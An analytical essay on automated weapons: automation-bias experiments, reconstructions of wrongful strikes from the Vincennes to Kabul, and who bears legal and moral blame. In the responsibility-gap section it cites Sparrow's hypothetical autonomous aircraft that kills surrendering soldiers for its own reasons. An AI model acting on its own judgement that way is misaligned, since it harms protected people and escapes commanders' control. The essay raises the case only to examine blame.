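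Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to overlook problems the automation had not flagged, and to follow its directives when other instruments contradicted them. The airline crews also showed automation bias. These experiments are old and come from aviation, but they directly tested the effect of adding a second person, and they do not support the idea that two people at the same screen catch many more errors than one.

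More recent evidence shows how easily an adviser can sway trained people. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 military cadets worked for three months with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a human for the rest. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians, with five options ranging from one extreme to the other. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, and about half the cadets changed their answer, whether the advice came from the robot or the human. It then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. Slightly more than half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

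This question was about values and had no correct answer, so the result is not direct evidence of how well people spot a misidentified lorry. Some cadets may also have assumed that being asked a second time meant they should give a different answer. Still, if the latest advice carries that much weight, a reviewer who speaks last could have more influence than their reasons justify. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together. For an attack, this could mean showing the supervisor the evidence that the vehicle is a launcher alongside the evidence that it is a farm lorry. An army could also hide the software's label and the first reviewer's verdict from the second reviewer, which would at least make the two judgements more independent.

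### Letting the supervisor switch it off

Prabhala and Gallimore (2004), in *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*, tested a remedy that gets less attention. Twelve volunteers each controlled three simulated combat drones in missions lasting just under six minutes. An aid that could label targets as friend or foe was always on in one condition, absent in another, and available for the volunteers to switch on and off in a third.

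When the aid was right only half the time, people correctly identified about 90 percent of targets without it, about 86 percent with it always on, and about 96 percent when they could turn it on and off themselves. They wrongly identified 5 percent of targets without the aid, 11 to 12 percent with it always on, and 2 to 3 percent when they controlled it.

Prabhala and Gallimore's results cast doubt on their suggestion that people trusted the aid too much when it was always on. In that condition, people were right 86.1 percent of the time when the aid was right and 85.2 percent when it was wrong. If they had followed it blindly, they would have done much worse when it was wrong. The labels may have distracted people more than they misled them, and a switch to turn the aid on and off would help with distraction too.

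The improvement is large for such a simple change, but only twelve people took part. In another experiment, people who could choose their level of automation performed nearly as well as under full automation, but they understood the situation and handled faults no better than before. Letting people choose when to use the software is therefore a promising way to reduce ordinary errors, but there is less reason to think it prepares them for a failure.

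Overall, the tests suggest that giving the supervisor more to do or more to check works better than reminders to be careful. None of these remedies has had a successful trial with working weapon crews.

### Students, volunteers and trained crews

Laboratory experiments are good at showing causes. Holbrook and colleagues assigned the robot's disagreement at random, so the disagreement must have made people reverse their answers. The effect also appears in university laboratories, in nine countries, among cadets and in airline cockpits, so it would be surprising if trained crews were wholly immune.

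The rates from online volunteers are probably too high for trained people. A sensor operator who has spent years looking at vehicles from above has far more knowledge for judging a computer's label than someone who learned three aircraft features ten minutes ago. Crews also hear about at least some of their mistakes and expect to answer for them.

Other differences point the opposite way. Prabhala and Gallimore's missions lasted six minutes and the cadets' aircraft task about 12, which left little time to get bored. The advice in most of these experiments was wrong about half the time. Software would have to be much more accurate to be fielded, and a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Crews in a real war may also be frightened, short of sleep and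 under pressure from superiors to strike quickly.

The aircraft experiments were also limited to measuring errors of commission. They gave participants no chance to overlook something because the software hadn't flagged it, which is the error that matters when a drone fails to flag the children beside a vehicle.

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting how operators behave matter most for numerical estimates. An army that needs to know what share of wrongful attacks its supervisors would stop has to test its own crews on long shifts, by slipping occasional false targets into the software's proposals. Airport security services do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to the X-rays that baggage screeners check.

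### Tired pilots make mistakes too

The case for supervised autonomy requires only that the machine and supervisor together make fewer mistakes than a person steering by hand. People who steer by hand also get tired, overloaded and bored. A drone pilot may watch an empty road for six hours before anything happens, so staying alert is a problem in teleoperation too. In Prabhala and Gallimore's manual condition, fresh volunteers misidentified 5 percent of targets and failed to identify another 5 percent.

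Holbrook and colleagues point out that American drone strikes, in which people have chosen the targets, have killed hundreds of civilians by official count and perhaps a few thousand by independent estimates. They attribute some of those deaths to ordinary human biases. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise argues that the main danger of military AI is how people use and over-rely on it, more than autonomy itself.

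Even with a poor supervisor, a machine can attack the wrong target less often than a human pilot. Suppose an overloaded pilot attacks the wrong target five times in 100. Software that is wrong twice in 100, with a supervisor who catches half of its mistakes, would do so once in 100. Keeping a person at the controls would then mean accepting four more wrongful attacks in every 100.

This argument is sound, and it is strongest against people who treat manual control as a guarantee. But it depends on knowing that the software is wrong twice in 100 in the place where it will be used, among the vehicles and people there. A pilot may realise that a village is unfamiliar and hold off, whereas the software's confidence scores can be as high there as they were on the test range. If the error rate in the village is 20 in 100, a supervisor who catches half the errors lets ten through.

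The number of wrongful attacks depends on how many attacks are made as well as on the error rate. An error rate of 5 percent over 100 attacks results in five wrongful attacks, while 1 percent over 1,000 attacks results in ten. Armed forces want supervised autonomy largely because it would let them attack more often with fewer personnel, so more people could be wrongly killed even if the error rate for each attack fell.

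## What have wrongful strikes shown about each arrangement?

Military inquiries have reconstructed a few wrongful strikes in enough detail to show how people and machines divided the work. The table compares five of these strikes. It also includes allegations about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. The allegations come from journalists' interviews, and the Israeli army disputes them.

| Case | What the machine decided | What people decided | Time available | Discipline |
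|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 | That the aircraft was a missile | To engage it | About one minute | None known |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | That a missile was coming, and perhaps when to launch | To launch, or only to get ready (accounts differ) | Not public | Army board recommended one reprimand; Central Command announced no discipline |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | The aircraft's position, height and speed | That it was a fighter, and to fire | Seven minutes from detection, under one for the captain's final decision | One letter of censure, later withdrawn |
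| Uruzgan, 2010 | Nothing about the target | Who was in the vehicles, and to attack | Nearly four hours | Four reprimands, two admonishments |
| Kabul, 2021 | Nothing about the target, as far as is public | Which car to follow, and to attack | About eight hours | None |
| Lavender, from 2023 (alleged) | Which people to propose as targets | Whether to approve each one | About 20 seconds each | None known |

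### The Patriot and the Tornado

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It needs an operator's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the operator can only veto. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, describes the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what it does.

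On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, based on the jet's flight path and its failure to answer an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The criteria were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

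The battery crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight for them and had about a minute to decide whether to engage. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

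The crew had a minute, which was enough time to press a button but gave them little chance to check the computer's classification against other information. The British inquiry concluded that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had the authority to hold fire but almost no reason to use it, because waiting would have seemed very dangerous to people who believed a missile was about to hit them, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

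The British inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. An American board reached a similar conclusion, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, and US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty equipment. The British explanation was broader. It listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot side, including the classification criteria and the crew's training. Some friend-or-foe equipment is bound to fail in a large air campaign, so a battery needs another way to recognise a friendly aircraft.

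### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they kept Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an attack. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

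The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarised a different account, given by Central Command. In that version, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain what had fooled the operators. Hawley, who had studied the shootdowns for the Army, did explain it, but he published his account 14 years later.

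The standby procedure was supposed to give people a chance to approve an attack. If Hawley is right, it failed because making a launcher ready in automatic mode also released the missile. If Central Command is right, people did order the attack, and agreement between two batteries made them more confident in a mistaken judgment. In both accounts, the officers relied on their Patriot equipment for information about the target.

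The accounts of discipline also differ. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for failing to call off the missile after launch. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements could be true if senior commanders rejected the board's recommendation. Hawley considered the reprimand undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

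### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate is a serious problem. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over the 30 days, alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be about friendly aircraft. Telling an operator that the software was right 99.99 percent of the time would badly mislead them about how far to trust an alarm.

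The best argument for the automatic mode comes from the same figures. All nine missiles threatened areas that the Patriots were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Hawley accepts that a ballistic missile attack can move too fast for people to control each step.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed them from combat, because permission would often have come too late. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that would have tested the restriction, so its effect on missile defence is unknown.

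The Army later added oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. He argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Tornado case fits that judgement because, although the Patriot crew had completed their training, that training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

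### A crew that misread a working computer

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

The cruiser's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft, but the crew had to determine their type and decide whether to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that Aegis's sensor data were accurate. The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and sending a civilian code.

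The crew's first mistake involved the friend-or-foe equipment, which an operator pointed at the area around the airport without adjusting the range as the airliner flew away. The equipment picked up a military code once, possibly from another aircraft on the ground. The crew had intelligence linking that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, so the operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else challenged the identification.

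Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and eventually began shouting. His console should have shown it climbing. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested that stress and a firm belief that the aircraft was hostile had led him to misread the data. The captain's main adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he trusted his colleagues and passed the report on.

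The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, which left him less than a minute for the final decision. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He decided he could wait no longer when it was about nine miles away.

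Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship, and that the crew would have assumed the aircraft was hostile even without the F-14 label.

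Crowe's reasoning weakens the argument that this case supports more automation, even though the computer had the correct height and the crew did not. A computer programmed to treat an unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas as hostile could have read the height correctly and fired anyway. A better display might have helped more. The large screens that the captain used did not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended adding an indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

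Crist gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for not making sure his information was accurate. Crowe recommended cancelling it, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face discipline. Crowe mainly blamed Iran, saying it had started the gunboat battle and let an airliner fly into it. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

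### Nearly four hours over Uruzgan

In the Patriot and Vincennes cases, people believed they were about to come under attack and had very little time, but those involved in a strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010 had most of a morning. American helicopters destroyed vehicles in a convoy of three carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

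A crew in Nevada was steering a Predator drone above the convoy while video analysts in Florida watched the same pictures. An Army captain on the ground had the authority to order an attack, but his unit was miles from the vehicles and could not see them. The drone supplied the pictures, and people made every judgement about who was in the vehicles. The strike was directed remotely, but helicopter crews, rather than the drone's pilot, fired the missiles.

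The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times reconstruction, reports that the crew of another aircraft saw two of the vehicles flash their headlights at 5:08 a.m. Six minutes later, the captain's unit said he intended to destroy the vehicles and the people in them. Under the rules, he first had to establish that they had weapons and posed an imminent threat.

At 5:37 the drone pilot reported that an analyst had seen one or more children. The camera operator did not believe it, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to identify children than rifles. He then radioed the ground unit that there was "a possible rifle and two possible children". Later the unit asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers, and the camera operator said they looked more like adolescents or teenagers, although as many as four of the passengers were under six.

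By 8:43 the convoy had turned away and was 12 miles from the soldiers. That should have made an attack seem less likely, but the drone crew thought the vehicles were probably trying to get round the soldiers' position. The captain called in the helicopters shortly before nine.

The official investigators praised the captain for showing "tactical patience". He asked for more information and waited for it, but he had stated his intention within minutes, and the people advising him knew what he needed to hear to act on it. Holder (2021) studied the transcripts in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* and found that the crew concentrated on meeting the requirements for a lawful strike: weapons, men of military age and movements that looked like an attack. He argues that the crew assessed the evidence in ways that kept the strike permissible, without seriously considering that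 they might have the wrong people. He does not claim that they knew the passengers were civilians.

The transcripts support much of this. The crew doubted a report of children more readily than a report of a rifle, and interpreted a change of direction as hostile. Holder acknowledges having no comparable records from other strikes, so he can't show how common this behaviour is. The case does suggest that a longer approval process with more people won't necessarily catch an error if everyone is looking for reasons to approve.

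The investigators criticised the drone crew for inaccurate reporting and the command posts for failing to analyse the situation properly. General McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. Nobody faced a court martial, but these administrative penalties were the heaviest confirmed punishment in any of the cases in the table.

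### Eight hours at Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired on a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. According to OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021), the strike killed Zemerai Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans, and US forces expected another attack.

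Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reported that a team in Qatar had built its case against Ahmadi over eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the later investigation, told reporters, including one from Janes, that he had no reason to question the original intelligence. The mistake was probably linking it to that particular house and car. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a child was visible on the surveillance video minutes before the strike.

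Said thought the team had not had enough time to reach sound conclusions, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Eight hours is short for working out a stranger's daily life, and he may have been thinking of strikes that follow days or weeks of watching. But it is nearly 500 times as long as the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado. At both Uruzgan and Kabul, people used the extra time to collect more observations, which they interpreted to fit what they already believed. Said's first recommendation was procedures against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. He also recommended sharing information better during an operation and reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike.

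Said found no violation of law and no negligence, and left decisions about discipline to the chain of command. Two senior commanders reviewed his findings and recommended no discipline. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin endorsed their recommendations.

People controlled every step of the Kabul strike, but it still killed ten civilians by mistake, and nobody was punished. Those who think the mistake was blameless would not call this impunity. People were equally in charge at Uruzgan, and that strike did lead to reprimands. The difference seems to depend more on what the investigators and commanders concluded about the individuals than on who or what controlled the weapon.

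Supporters of human control can fairly reply that both strikes show human control done badly. The team might have noticed more if someone had been assigned to argue that Ahmadi was an aid worker. That would be a reason to improve the process, but the presence of a person doesn't prove that the process is good.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The allegations about Lavender concern an arrangement in which a computer proposes targets and people approve them. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked Israeli news outlets, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the army had used Lavender in Gaza to rate how likely people were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

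According to the officers, the army gave broad approval for using these lists after checking a sample and finding the system right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said another system alerted them when a marked person had gone home, so that the air force could bomb the house. They also said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

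The figures show what such a process would mean if the allegations are correct. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks for one person. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Confirming that each target was male would catch hardly any of those errors, because most of the men wrongly listed would pass the same check. (The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.)

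The Israeli army denied this account, saying it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

The two sides may be partly disagreeing about words, since software that cross-references intelligence could also rank people. The important disagreement is over whether analysts examined each person independently, treating the software's output as a lead to check, or spent 20 seconds looking for a male voice or name. If they did the latter, they were in the position of the approver who sees only a label, a score and a button. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but they are anonymous, and the army has not released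 records that would let outsiders test its denial. The accounts are good reason for an independent inquiry, but they are weaker evidence than the recordings from the Vincennes.

### Few cases, and no count of the rest

These cases can't show which arrangement makes the fewest mistakes. The Patriots were defending against missiles, while the drone crews were trying to identify people on the ground, which is a different and often harder task. Comparing error rates would require many strikes of the same kind under each arrangement.

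Public inquiries also tend to follow strikes that went visibly wrong. An allied air force will ask about its missing jet, and nobody can hide the loss of an airliner. The US military at first defended the Kabul strike, and admitted the mistake only after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements that day. The military might still count a similar strike as a success if it happened in a remote district that reporters couldn't reach.

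Secrecy limits the evidence further. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) is a short public summary of Said's investigation, and his full report is classified. The New York Times had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages from a separate military investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Said also warned against drawing wider conclusions from the strike, calling it "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions that warning because his own account raised doubts about the methods behind other drone strikes. Both positions are hard to test without records of those other strikes.

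More recent cases add little so far. In 2026, friendly fire brought down a jet in Kuwait without killing anyone. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* treats the shootdown as a warning about automated weapons. But it is press commentary and does not investigate which decisions were automated and which the operators made, so it is too early to blame the software or the operators.

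Of the weapons discussed here, only the Patriot has a public count of its successes. In Iraq it engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 percent of its engagements were mistakes. That rate matters to a commander deciding how far to trust the next alarm. For a pilot wondering whether it is safe to fly home, the relevant figure is two aircraft shot down in 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,500.

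Holder recommends that governments release transcripts, cockpit recordings and video from ordinary strikes as well as notorious ones. Researchers could then find out whether crews who attacked the right people had examined the evidence more carefully than the crew at Uruzgan, or had made the same assumptions and happened to be right.

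## Who is accountable when the wrong person is killed?

Suppose drone 4, one of the twelve searching farmland for rocket launchers, destroys a lorry loaded with pipes and kills the farmer standing beside it. Drone 7's software had labelled the lorry a launcher, and an approver who saw one small picture agreed. The farmer's family may want an explanation, an apology, a criminal trial or enough money to keep the farm going. No single person or institution necessarily owes them all of these.

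Moral blame depends on whether someone acted badly, given what they knew and could do. Criminal guilt is narrower, because prosecutors have to prove a defined offence, usually including a guilty state of mind. A commander can also be guilty of failing to control subordinates who commit crimes. A state can owe reparation for what its armed forces did even if no soldier is guilty of anything, and a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product.

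*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. Accountability, for example, depends heavily on how people and machines divide the work. The table compares accountability for the farmer's death under three arrangements, assuming that nobody meant to kill a civilian.

| | Teleoperation | Central computer, one approver | On-board decision, veto |
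|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Operator, if the picture was good enough to reveal the mistake | Approver, commander and whoever set the software's criteria, in shares that are hard to fix | Commander and designers; supervisor only if a veto was possible in time |
| Criminal guilt | Operator, but only for negligence under national law | Approver, on the same terms but with a better excuse | Hard to prove against anyone |
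| Commander's liability for subordinates | Only if the operator committed a crime | Only if the approver did | Usually no human crime to answer for |
| State's responsibility | If its forces broke the laws of war | The same | The same |
| Maker's liability | Faulty controls, camera or link | Also faulty classification | Also faulty target selection |

If nobody approves the central computer's choices, the middle column loses its approver and looks much like the right-hand one, without the supervisor.

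### Why carelessness is seldom a war crime

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the court can normally convict only a person who acted "with intent and knowledge". For a death, the person must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The approver who mistook the lorry for a launcher meant to destroy a launcher. Article 32 makes a mistake of fact a defence if it rules out the required state of mind, and does not require the mistake to be reasonable.

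A pilot who steers a missile all the way onto the lorry after a careless glance has the same defence, that the mistake was unintentional. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it. General Joseph Votel, announcing the results of the investigation, said the label "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Keeping a person in control of the weapon therefore does much less for criminal accountability than people often assume.

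The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians, makes it a grave breach to attack them "wilfully". In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. On that reading, an approver who thought "that could well be a farm lorry" and pressed the button anyway might be guilty, but one who never considered the possibility would not be. Judges at the International Criminal Court, however, have generally read Article 30 of the court's statute as excluding recklessness.

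National military law can punish simple negligence. An American soldier, for example, can be court-martialed for dereliction of duty. But prosecutors still have to show that the soldier was less careful than a reasonable person in the same position would have been, and approvers who followed their training have a strong defense. The service that trained them also usually decides whether to prosecute.

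Suppose a commander approves 1,000 attacks from a computer-generated list that he knows is 90 percent accurate. He can be practically certain that about 100 will be aimed at the wrong people, even though each target is probably lawful. A prosecutor could argue that he knew wrongful deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. That argument is largely untested, and a court that accepted it would have to set a minimum accuracy for such lists, which the laws of war have never done.

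### A commander with no guilty subordinate

Command responsibility looks more promising because it has a lower standard of fault. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or *should have known* about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for investigation. "Should have known" covers commanders who were careless about what their troops were doing.

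However, the rule applies only if someone else has committed a crime. The court tries only human beings, and a drone that selects the wrong target has not committed an offence. The approver has not committed one either if they honestly mistook the lorry for a launcher. A commander could therefore go to prison under Article 28 for carelessly ignoring reports that his soldiers were murdering farmers, but not for carelessly ignoring reports that his drones kept mistaking farm lorries for launchers.

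Prosecutors could try to convict the commander directly. A commander who sent the drones into a crowded town, knowing that their software could not tell launchers from lorries, would come close to attacking civilians on purpose. The case would be harder to decide if the software usually worked.

Commanders are hard to convict even when their subordinates are human. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, for murders, rapes and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, partly because they found that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties he faced as a "remote commander" in another country. An officer whose drones had lost contact with headquarters could make a similar argument, although a prosecutor could reply that the officer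 chose a weapon that would keep attacking without contact.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders use "advance control directives" to settle beforehand what an autonomous system may do. It considers whether a planning team should share responsibility for a fleet's later decisions, but says that tying actions in war to specific people is critical. It also warns that subordinates who receive delayed or wrong data may carry out orders that don't match the commander's intent, and recommends simulating such failures before a mission. A signed directive would make it much easier to prove what a commander had allowed, and could show that he had read the test results and sent the drones anyway. It would not make his conduct a crime if existing law did not.

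### What states and manufacturers owe

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether a pilot, a central computer or a drone picked the target. The victim's family does not have to identify a guilty individual, so automation weakens state responsibility less than any other kind.

State responsibility has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to show that the state broke a rule, and the rules on protecting civilians mostly require armed forces to do what is feasible. A state whose army took every feasible precaution and still killed a farmer may owe nothing. Second, families rarely have a court to go to and usually depend on their own government to press a claim. Iran's government pressed one over Flight 655, which led to the settlement of 1996. If the farmer's government has collapsed or is allied with the army that killed him, his family has nobody to press theirs.

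Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war caused by autonomous weapons, even when no person acted wilfully. Her later article *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to every weapon and to lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. States would pay for the harm they caused to civilians in war without anyone having to prove fault, much as a company that stores explosives may have to pay when they go off.

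States have already accepted such a rule for space objects. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches one is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

Crootof's scheme would also give armies a financial reason to buy better software. If an army owed a million dollars for each wrongful death, an update that cut wrongful deaths from 20 to 10 a year would save it ten million dollars a year. Critics could object that a rich state would treat the payments as a fee for killing, but the scheme would leave criminal law in place, and many families now receive nothing. A more serious objection is that a state that expects to pay has a reason to deny that the dead were civilians, and most states would be judging claims against themselves unless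 they agreed to an independent body.

Manufacturers are well protected, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed a suit by families of passengers on Flight 655 against the government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system.

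Those rules made some sense when a contractor built a helicopter hatch to an approved drawing. But the maker of targeting software may choose the training pictures and the threshold for a match, so it helps decide whether the farmer's lorry counts as a target. A government that specified only "95 percent accuracy" arguably never approved the defect that killed him. A court might accept that argument, but *Koohi* would still be an obstacle because it barred claims arising from combat, regardless of how the companies had designed their equipment.

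### The argument for a responsibility gap

Changing the law could in principle fix its failures. Some philosophers think there is a more basic problem, because with certain machines nobody may deserve the blame. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading moral theories can assign to people and how much, according to strong intuitions, somebody ought to bear.

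Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, set out the argument in numbered premises. With its supporting reasons added, it runs as follows:

1. People are to blame only for what they can sufficiently control. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she had the car checked and could not have foreseen the failure.
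2. A machine that learns changes after it leaves its makers, who cannot fully predict or control what it does later.
3. The commander who sends it out cannot control its choices either. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer or commander to blaming parents for the actions of children who have left home.
4. The machine cannot be to blame. Sparrow ties moral responsibility to the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
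5. So it may do harm for which nobody can justly take the blame.

Sparrow adds that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow's example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. Sparrow stipulates this to sharpen the question, but it makes the example very different from the farmer's death, in which drone 7's software mistook pipes for rocket tubes. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a more likely case, in which everyone takes reasonable care to foresee failures but an unpredictable interaction between the weapon and its surroundings still leads to an unlawful attack.

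The second step is the weakest. Someone who cannot predict a particular mistake may still be able to control the risk of mistakes. A tyre company cannot say which of its tyres will burst, but it is to blame if it knowingly sells tyres that burst too often. Similarly, the person who set the threshold loosely enough to admit a lorry full of pipes could have foreseen that farmers might be killed, even without knowing which ones. Someone is usually to blame if designers did not test the software where the army meant to use it, or if the army did not keep to those conditions. If both did, there may be a small remainder of accidents that nobody is to blame for.

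In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the third step. He argues that commanders can have the control that responsibility requires, because whether an autonomous weapon does harm can depend on what they order. A commander who sends soldiers to take a village doesn't control when each soldier fires either, but people still hold commanders responsible for what follows.

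This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that control requires steering. But although the commander controlled whether drone 4 flew, he is fully to blame only if he could also have foreseen that it might kill a farmer. If, according to the test reports, the software never confused lorries with launchers, he had no warning. The blame then falls on whoever wrote the reports, or on nobody if the testers were careful too.

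In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when these gaps occur, and that even if they do occur, it is unclear why they should worry anyone. He rejects the claims that gaps would have seriously bad consequences and that they would violate the principles of just conduct in war. People already accept that some deaths are nobody's fault, as when lightning strikes a walker. Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that gaps may arise but hold that a weapon's benefits can outweigh them.

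Königs is right that a responsibility gap is not automatically objectionable. If a careful army with accurate software killed one farmer where human pilots would have killed five, it would be odd to prefer the five deaths because someone could be blamed for them. The comparison with lightning fails in one respect, though, because nobody decides to release lightning. An army chooses to use a weapon that may kill people without anyone being at fault, and may choose it partly for that reason. The army also gets the benefits while the farmer bears the risk.

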